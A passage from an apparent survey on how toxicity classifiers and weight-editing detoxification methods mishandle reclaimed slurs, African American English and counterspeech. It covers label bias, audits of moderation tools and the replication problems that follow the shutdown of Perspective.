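A classifier that recognises every quotation could still misjudge reclaimed slurs, because someone who proudly calls himself queer is using the word, not quoting it.

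### Telling a classifier who is speaking

Recognising a reclaimed slur often requires knowing something about the speaker. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective scored text without information about the sender, the target or the conversation. *MultiPRIDE* (Rosso, 2025), a recent competition, tested whether information about the author helps. It invited teams to detect reclaimed LGBTQ slurs in English, Spanish and Italian, using the posts and anything they could infer about the posts' context.

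*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 19 teams. Five native speakers labelled each of 4,983 posts, and the organisers tried to balance the annotators by gender and LGBTQ identity. In the table, an agreement of 0 means that annotators agreed no more than expected by chance, and 1 means that they agreed perfectly. The last two columns give the best macro F1, which weights performance on reclaimed and other posts equally and has a maximum of 1.

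| Language | Posts | Reclaimed | Annotator agreement | Best F1, post only | Best F1, post and author's biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 19% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 15% | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| English | 1,711 | 9% | 0.16 | 0.64 | No biographies |

A system that called every English post "not reclaimed" would score about 0.48, so 0.64 is a modest score. The winning English system gave Claude 4.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, information about reclaimed terms. But the English labels are doubtful, because annotators barely agreed and one example post labelled as reclaimed uses a slur for transgender people only as shorthand for a car's transmission.

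Spelling probably explains some of the success in Italian. Scrambled forms of one slur, such as "forci", appeared only in reclaimed posts, so a system could classify those posts correctly without detecting intent. The organisers also searched for posts containing words such as "pride" and "rainbow", and they warn that systems may rely on such cues.

Adding biographies helped surprisingly little. It lowered the score in 15 of 24 comparisons and raised it by at most 0.034. One team blamed generic biographies such as "Music lover". Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a separate model to estimate whether an author was LGBTQ, but their system scored below the organisers' baseline in both Italian and Spanish. They also warn against using it to infer or expose anyone's identity. Giving a classifier information about speakers' identities might help it judge slurs better,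 but it would reduce their privacy.

### Why removing a direction is blunter than scoring a text

A classifier can take more context into account, and a developer can change its instructions or overrule it, but a permanent edit to a model's weights applies to every text the model later processes.

The last layer shows what this does to a slur. There, the model gives each possible next token a score equal to the dot product of the token's output vector u and the representation h. Projecting out a direction v of length 1 changes that score by

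−(u·v)(v·h).

Suppose u·v is 2 for a slur, and v·h is 3 when the model is about to write a threat. The slur's score falls by 6, which divides its odds relative to an unaffected word by e⁶, or about 400. If v·h is also 3 when the model is about to quote the slur in a history of segregation, the odds fall by the same factor. The speaker and the purpose affect the size of this drop only if they change v·h.

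The outcome therefore depends on whether the direction tracks hostility or offensive words. If it tracked hostility, v·h might be only 0.5 in the history, and the odds of the slur would fall by a factor of 2.7. If it tracks offensive words, the edit will suppress the slur where it is appropriate, as in counterspeech, history and fiction.

The evidence so far suggests that detoxification removes words rather than hostile uses of them. The removed directions mostly promote obscenities, and the HateCheck results suggest that classifiers' labels do little to help a method separate reclaimed slurs from hostile ones. The model's training data may also have contained few reclaimed uses. Welbl and colleagues note that C4, the web text they used for training, had already been filtered by keyword, which also excluded harmless uses of some slurs and insults. A model trained on few such examples may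 never have learned to represent the two uses differently.

An edit may be less blunt in practice than the formula suggests, because ProFS and GloSS edit only the feed-forward weights. Attention, which carries information from one token to another, can still copy words from the prompt. An edited model might therefore repeat a slur the user has typed but rarely introduce one itself, although the published tests of these methods don't measure this. A developer could also keep an unedited copy of the model for historians or novelists, or use conditional steering. The steering gate would have to recognise reclaimed slurs better than the classifiers above do.

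### Writing a reclaimed slur unprompted

Welbl and colleagues argue for letting a model lose reclaimed slurs. They accept that members of marginalised groups can reclaim offensive terms and use them safely, but they don't believe generated text can safely include them, because a language model has no identity. They acknowledge that this approach is wrong for some applications, but don't say which.

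The argument for removing reclaimed slurs is strong when a model speaks in its own voice. A reclaimed slur can express solidarity because the speaker belongs to the group the slur targets. A chatbot belongs to no such group, so a user it greets with a reclaimed slur has little reason to take the greeting as friendly, and almost nothing is lost if the model can no longer give it.

Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026), in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, raise a related worry about appropriation, which covers whole varieties of English as well as slurs. Standard language ideology is the false belief that some varieties of a language are better than others. Smith and colleagues criticise models for treating standard American English as the default, but they also see dangers in models that imitate minority varieties:

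- Technology companies can profit from a community's language without giving the community any say. A ChatGPT extension that promises "Gen Z" slang frequently produces AAE, which hides where the expressions came from.
- Critics have described white people's use of AAE as "linguistic minstrelsy", and a fluent model makes such imitation easier.
- Imitation helps people deceive a community, as Russian misinformation bots did by posing as Black people online.
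- The imitation may be insulting. In one study of ChatGPT, native speakers of minority varieties more often found demeaning content in replies that imitated their variety than in replies to standard English.

Smith and colleagues also cite research in which AAE speakers preferred chatbots that used mainstream English. That supports using mainstream English by default, but the preference is little evidence of whether a chatbot should be able to help users with their own AAE.

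They don't conclude that models should write only standard English. A speaker who wants a reply in a minority variety and can't get one receives worse service, and suppressing the variety can contribute to its erasure. They think no single behaviour is right for a general-purpose chatbot, so the question is who has the authority to decide. A developer who projects out a direction decides for every user, and may not know that the direction includes reclaimed language.

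### Continuing a user's text

The argument from identity is much weaker when a model helps someone else write. Suppose a gay novelist asks for the next page of a scene where friends tease each other with reclaimed slurs. The novelist will publish the words and be responsible for them, so the model's lack of identity hardly matters. The worry about appropriation still applies, because the model can't check who the user is. Gligorić and colleagues note that a term may be acceptable from one person but not from another.

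*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to decide whether leaving something out does harm. Erasure here means a social harm, not the technical removal of a concept from a model's representations. The paper defines it as the de-emphasis of a target compared with a better alternative, and an analyst has to specify six components. The table applies them to the novelist's scene.

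| Component | The novelist's scene |
|---|---|
| Target: who or what disappears | The way these friends talk |
| Object of analysis: where to look for the loss | The page that the model writes |
| Background conditions: patterns that the output shouldn't repeat | A history of moderation systems silencing LGBTQ speech |
| Base knowledge: what the output should reflect | The novelist's manuscript |
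| Alternative: what a better output would be | A page in the same voice |
| De-emphasis: how the output falls short | The slurs vanish or the dialogue turns formal |

Given these choices, a sanitised page counts as erasure, but a recipe without slurs doesn't, because a request for a recipe doesn't call for them. The argument from erasure therefore applies mainly to text that a user has started or described. It can sometimes also apply to content the user didn't specify, since Liu and colleagues observe that researchers often look for erasure across many outputs. If a model wrote a thousand stories about gay life and no character ever used a reclaimed slur, the pattern might amount to erasure even if no single story did.

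Hostile slurs can also be worth keeping. Liu and colleagues cite research on how softening sexist language in translation can erase the depiction of domestic violence in fiction. A model that can't write a racist character's dialogue could weaken a novel about racism in the same way. Liu and colleagues also cite evidence that blocklists meant to stop harmful speech can prevent discussion of race.

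The definition clarifies the disagreement but doesn't resolve it. Someone worried about appropriation could choose a different background condition, such as outsiders profiting from Black speech, and then prefer a page in standard English to an imitation of AAE. The case for writing in AAE seems stronger for the novelist, who has already supplied the voice, than for an anonymous user who asks for a hundred social media posts in it.

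### Understanding a slur

A model's lack of identity and the risk of appropriation give it little reason to stop understanding slurs. A user might paste in a message and ask whether it is a threat or a joke between friends. Gligorić and colleagues list other settings where people need to mention harmful language, including journalism, education, legal proceedings and personal testimony. A model that misread such language could fail people reporting abuse.

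Smith and colleagues raise one objection to models understanding a minority variety: bots that can understand and imitate it could infiltrate a community's online spaces and help others monitor the community. But that danger depends largely on who operates the bot, and making every model worse at the variety would also harm speakers who rely on these models.

Detoxification may damage a model's ability to produce a word more than its ability to understand it. Welbl and colleagues found that their most heavily filtered model was much worse at predicting toxic text. Its perplexity was 2.5 times the original model's on the web pages that Perspective scored as most toxic, compared with 1.2 times on the least toxic pages. But the filtered model's representations kept most of the information needed to recognise toxicity. A probe trained on them detected it with an F1 score of 0.73, compared with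 0.78 for the original model.

That experiment filtered the training data instead of removing directions, so projection could behave differently. Detecting toxic comments is also easier than telling a hostile use of a word from a friendly one. After ProFS or autoencoder steering, edited models gave encouraging answers about the history and harm of offensive words, but those answers don't test this distinction either, because a model can explain what a slur means in general and still misinterpret a friend who uses it.

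## What changes when a different classifier supplies the labels

If biased labels cause part of the damage, a better classifier should reduce it. How much switching helps depends on the new classifier's errors and on whether researchers recompute the removed directions from its labels. Perspective's closure will force many researchers to switch anyway, and labels have changed even when researchers kept the same classifier.

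### The same prompts scored again

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective in February 2023. At the same threshold of 0.5, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 under the published 2020 scores to 11,676. The paper reports a 49% drop, although these counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

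Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and words such as "black", "white" and "sex" were common in the prompts that became non-toxic. But the score for "They have made assloads of animated shorts" rose from 0.14 to 0.60, so the newer version apparently detected more swear words without getting better at distinguishing how people use them.

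Any direction computed from the 2020 labels is based on data that counts all those football clubs as examples of toxicity. Wang and colleagues built one of their BERT subspaces from this dataset in 2021, and the labeling errors may help explain why that subspace transferred worst to other comments.

The update also changed comparisons between models. The HELM benchmark had tested 37 language models on these prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models' old outputs, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and this shifted 24 places in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd.

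The ranking of detoxification methods changed too. UDDIA's average worst-case score fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, yet UDDIA looked more toxic relative to its competitors than before, and DAPT looked less toxic. The competitors' results in UDDIA's paper came from an earlier paper, so they were probably scored with an older, harsher version of Perspective than UDDIA's own results were. Saglam and Kalogerias avoided this problem by rerunning and rescoring every method in their comparison.

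### Thresholds and attributes

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, an open classifier that Unitary trained on data from a Jigsaw competition. The classifier gave "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" a score of 0.68, and the same sentence with "Muslim" just under 0.90. At a threshold of 0.5 both sentences are labeled toxic, at 0.7 only the second is, and at 0.9 neither is. So the threshold determines whether a bias in the scores affects the labels.

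The classifier still flagged more tweets in AAE than in WAE at every threshold except the extremes. Ghimire ran it on 10,000 tweets in each dialect, and the average scores were 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for WAE. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in content.

Researchers also choose different thresholds. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of chatbot conversations, counts a message as toxic if Detoxify scores it above 0.1, whereas studies that use RealToxicityPrompts usually set Perspective's threshold at 0.5.

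The choice of attribute also matters, because Perspective scores TOXICITY, IDENTITY_ATTACK and four other attributes separately. Hartmann and colleagues found that some researchers use TOXICITY to measure hate speech without acknowledging the mismatch, while others use IDENTITY_ATTACK, which is closer to hate speech. IDENTITY_ATTACK should also respond less to casual swearing.

For projection, however, IDENTITY_ATTACK creates a new problem, because attacks on a group usually name the group. Suppose that 95% of identity attacks do so, compared with 5% of other comments. Even with perfect labels, the difference in means is then

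d = t + 0.9g,

where t is the direction for hostility and g the direction for naming a group. Projecting out d removes about 45% of the group-naming component. Researchers could avoid this by comparing the attacks with harmless texts that name the same groups.

### The available sources of labels

Several tools could replace Perspective. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free online service. Llama Guard, from Meta, and ShieldGemma, from Google, are guard models that check text against a written policy. A general language model can also label text if a researcher gives it instructions. The table draws mainly on the review by Hartmann and colleagues and on the audits discussed below it.

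| Source | What it marks | Training data or rules | Known weakness | Version control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Rude or disrespectful comments likely to make people leave | Labels from raters Jigsaw never documented | Flags harmless AAE, reclaimed slurs and counterspeech | None; some updates arrive unannounced |
| Detoxify | Jigsaw's idea of toxicity | Three public Jigsaw competitions | Scores swearing as toxic whatever the intent | Users can keep a copy |
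| OpenAI's endpoint | Thirteen fixed categories of harm | OpenAI's own categories | Misses harmful text in dialect | One name can cover successive models |
| Llama Guard | Fourteen categories, or a policy in the prompt | Meta's usage policy | Many verdicts concern privacy and intellectual property | Users can keep the model but must also record the prompt |
| ShieldGemma | Violations of a policy in the prompt | The policy the user supplies | Poor agreement with people on reclaimed slurs | Same as Llama Guard |
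| Language model as judge | Whatever the prompt describes | The prompt and the model's general training | Weak agreement with human toxicity ratings | Depends on fixing both model and prompt |
| Word list | Listed words | The compiler's choices | Flags harmless uses and misses hate without slurs | Users can keep a copy |

Detoxify and toxic-bert are the clearest examples of classifiers that seem like alternatives to Perspective but were trained on Jigsaw's data. Jigsaw also influences research that doesn't use Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues excluded 168 papers from their review after reading the full text, and most of these had used Jigsaw's competition data without using Perspective.

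The guard models use different definitions from the older classifiers, which can change what a projection removes. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) ran three guard models on 257,210 sentences that none of the study's word lists or older classifiers had flagged. Intellectual property and privacy accounted for 68.6% of the sentences that Llama Guard labeled unsafe. A direction computed from all of Llama Guard's labels could therefore partly encode copyright or personal data, so a developer would need to keep only the labels from relevant categories.

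### Audits of the newer tools

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) compared five commercial services on the same datasets. The table shows the error rates of Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint.

| Dataset | Harmless texts flagged, Perspective | Harmless texts flagged, OpenAI | Hateful texts missed, Perspective | Hateful texts missed, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, mostly implicit hate written by a language model | 1.2% | 5.6% | 75.4% | 33.2% |
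| Civil Comments | 3.3% | 17.1% | 20.9% | 25.6% |
| HateXplain, short explicit posts | 42.3% | 41.1% | 20.6% | 8.9% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus, real posts with stereotypes | 21.8% | 9.0% | 55.0% | 53.4% |

(OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen is doubtful, since the accuracy reported beside it implies about 54%.)

Neither Perspective nor OpenAI's endpoint is better on every dataset. Perspective's best overall result is on Civil Comments, which was released by Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, so its labels probably follow the same rules as Perspective's training data. On the Social Bias Inference Corpus, OpenAI's endpoint flagged less than half as many harmless texts as Perspective did.

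The services also make different kinds of mistakes. In a sample of false positives that the researchers read, neutral mentions of a group made up 15% of OpenAI's and 6% of Perspective's, while slurs accounted for 13% of OpenAI's and 23% of Perspective's. Yet OpenAI's scores changed the least among the five services when the researchers swapped one identity term for another in otherwise identical sentences. These queries date from 2024, and OpenAI may have changed the model since.

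More recent audits found errors in opposite directions. *Not Safe for All* (2026) rewrote 4,616 prompts for image generators in five dialects, including AAE. One text filter flagged too many harmless dialect prompts, whereas OpenAI's endpoint missed harmful prompts more often when they were in dialect. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) tested several detectors on posts by fans of romance games. In one test, Perspective caught 58% of the toxic posts, OpenAI's endpoint 12%, GPT-4o 40% and GPT-4o mini 72%. A researcher who changed detectors would get very different sets of toxic examples from the same posts.

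Reclaimed slurs remain difficult for all of these tools. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compared general language models and guard models with human judgments of three slurs. Agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the n-word, nearly every model agreed with people less often than chance. ShieldGemma did best among the guard models and WildGuard worst, so the choice of guard model can matter a great deal. Steering ShieldGemma improved its results, but only by lowering its scores for both reclaimed and hostile uses.

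Language models can also be unreliable judges of toxicity. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested three small models on 60 language varieties. Their accuracy varied little between dialects, which gave them an average consistency score of 96%, but they matched human labels only 49% of the time on a scale with several levels. The consistency score compares only overall accuracy, so a judge could overrate toxicity in one dialect, underrate it in another and still get a perfect score.

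*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. These models matched human preferences about 4% less often on AAE texts than on WAE ones, and they often scored the WAE version of a text higher. A language model used as a judge could easily do the same, although reward models are not toxicity classifiers.

Better instructions can help, as they did when Gligorić and colleagues had GPT-4 judge counterspeech. A language model may therefore be the best option for labelling quotations, even if it still judges reclaimed slurs unreliably.

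### How a swap moves the removed direction

The earlier sample of 1,000 invented texts shows how these differences affect a projection. Half of the texts are in AAE, and a fifth of each half is toxic. Four classifiers label the same texts, and each set of labels gives a difference in means, expressed in terms of t for toxicity and g for AAE.

| Classifier | Toxic texts caught, AAE / other | Harmless texts flagged, AAE / other | Direction | Dialect component removed |
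|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% / 90% | 30% / 5% | 0.53t + 0.23g | 16% |
| B | 90% / 90% | 10% / 5% | 0.72t + 0.05g | 0.6% |
| C | 50% / 90% | 5% / 5% | 0.70t − 0.14g | 4% |
| D | 30% / 90% | 20% / 5% | 0.44t | 0% |

The strongest argument for using a better classifier comes from replacing classifier A with classifier B, which turns the direction by about 19 degrees and nearly eliminates the loss of dialect. This happens even though B still flags harmless AAE texts twice as often as other harmless texts.

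Like OpenAI's endpoint in *Not Safe for All*, classifier C misses toxic text in dialect. It has no bias against harmless AAE, but its direction still contains dialect, with a negative sign, because AAE is now rarer among the flagged texts. Projection deletes the whole axis whatever its sign, so 4% of the dialect component disappears. Steering depends on the sign, so subtracting C's direction would push text towards AAE.

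Classifier D performs worst on AAE overall, but its false positives and false negatives cancel out. It flags the same number of texts in each half of the sample, so the direction contains no dialect information. A classifier's false-positive rate alone is therefore not enough to predict what a projection will remove.

A swap also leaves sampling bias in place, which tilts the direction even when every label is correct.

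The toxicity direction changes only if someone recomputes it. ProFS and REPO use text pairs that Lee and colleagues generated with a probe trained on Jigsaw's comments. Grading the edited model with Llama Guard instead of Detoxify doesn't change the edit. To change it, a researcher would have to relabel the comments, retrain the probe and generate new pairs, or write new pairs by hand.

### Circular grading

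Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers compared it with other systems in 83 of them. They used it to evaluate language models in 61, to study online discussion in 50 and to filter training data in 29. The other 18 were critiques. The review describes a loop in which researchers use Perspective's scores as labels to train a model, then use Perspective to evaluate that model.

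An invented example shows how the loop can reward the wrong change. A model writes 1,000 texts, and the grader flags 90% of the hostile ones, 30% of friendly AAE and 5% of other harmless text. A second, less biased grader flags only 5% of friendly AAE. One edit halves the hostility, while another leaves it unchanged and replaces friendly AAE with harmless WAE.

| Model | Hostile texts | Friendly AAE texts | Other harmless texts | Flagged by biased grader | Flagged by second grader |
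|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 200 | 700 | 18.5% | 13.5% |
| Half the hostility removed | 50 | 200 | 750 | 14.3% | 9.3% |
| All friendly AAE removed | 100 | 0 | 900 | 13.5% | 13.5% |

The biased grader ranks the second edit first, although that edit removed no abuse. If the labels had the same bias, the method would also be more likely to make that edit.

In most of the projection and steering results, Perspective or Detoxify grades methods whose directions came, directly or indirectly, from Jigsaw's labels, so the grader is related to the source of the directions. Saglam and Kalogerias use Perspective both to guide their method and to grade it. They also check the results with Detoxify, which makes it unlikely that the method merely exploits a quirk of Perspective, but this check can't detect errors that the two classifiers share.

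The reductions may be real even though the grading is circular. Human raters also found less toxicity after Welbl and colleagues filtered their training data. But no comparable human check by dialect exists for ProFS or GloSS, and a lower Detoxify score alone can't show which kind of text these methods removed.

### Correcting the labels

Zhou and colleagues compared ways to reduce bias in a toxicity classifier. Some methods changed the training procedure or discarded examples that looked too easy. Another changed the labels on AAE tweets. The researchers used GPT-3, an early large language model, to rewrite them in WAE. If a classifier labelled the WAE version harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets.

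| Training data | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Tweets flagged, African American authors | Tweets flagged, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Best filtered set | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelled | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Filtering reduced the false positives on AAE but barely changed the gap between authors, which went from 5.4 to 5.3 percentage points. Relabelling reduced the gap to 3.7 points, but the method is flawed because a rewrite can remove an insult along with the dialect. The researchers checked 50 of the changed labels by hand and agreed with 84% of them. They advise against relabelling this way in practice and recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts instead.

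People from the affected group can also judge how context changes a text. For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues made 109 sentence templates from non-binary authors' tweets and inserted different LGBTQ slurs. Six gender-queer annotators judged whether each sentence would be harmful coming from a member of the group the slur targets, and coming from an outsider. On sentences that suggested an in-group author, none of the language models tested had an F1 score above 0.24, where 1 is perfect. Telling the models who was speaking and asking them to reason step by step helped only a little. The test is deliberately hard, since Detoxify had scored the original tweets as highly toxic.

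Labels that depend on who is speaking could improve a projection even though the projection has no information about the speaker. Suppose a sentence containing a slur is harmless from an insider and harmful from an outsider, and the dataset includes it equally often with each label. Its representation is the same both times, so it cancels out of the difference in means. The direction then comes from texts that are hostile whoever writes them. If the dataset included only the outsider's version, the slur would become part of the direction.

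Disagreement between raters can be useful in a similar way. Hartmann and colleagues recommend recording how different groups rate a text instead of averaging their ratings. A researcher could then weight each text by the share of raters who find it harmful, without choosing a threshold. A tweet that three in ten raters call toxic would have a weight of 0.3 in the toxic average and 0.7 in the non-toxic one. This helps only if some of the raters understand the tweet.

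Correcting the few hundred pairs that ProFS needs would complement changes to the projection itself, such as protecting a dialect direction.

### Replication after Perspective closes

Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration and stopped accepting requests for access after February 2026. From 2027, nobody outside the company will be able to score a new text with Perspective. Researchers could still apply ProFS to a new model, since the text pairs and Detoxify don't depend on Perspective. But they couldn't compare a new method's results with the Perspective scores that Lee and colleagues or Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues published, so they would have to rerun the old methods and score all the outputs with another classifier.

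To preserve part of the record of Perspective's scores, Hartmann and colleagues used it to score 77 public datasets between May and August 2026. Their archive holds scores for 5.9 million texts on all six attributes. It covers RealToxicityPrompts, Civil Comments and HateCheck, so researchers can still study how Perspective treated identity terms or reclaimed slurs in those datasets. For RealToxicityPrompts, they can also compare scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026.

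The archive contains record identifiers and scores but no texts, so users must download the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available. Perspective never gave its model versions public identifiers, so the query date is the only clue to which version produced a score. The archive can't recover the scores that earlier versions would have given. For long documents, even the 2026 scores may cover only the opening, because Perspective scores only the first 501 characters.

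A researcher could score the archived texts with a replacement classifier and map its scores to Perspective's. This mapping might be accurate on average but wrong for AAE if the two classifiers treat the dialect differently, so the researcher would need to check it separately for each dialect and for texts that name a group.

For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions and calibrated scores. They have also asked Jigsaw to release Perspective's models and its instructions to raters. With the models, researchers could keep scoring detoxified text on the old scale. The instructions would help them find out whether Perspective's errors on AAE began with the guidance raters received.
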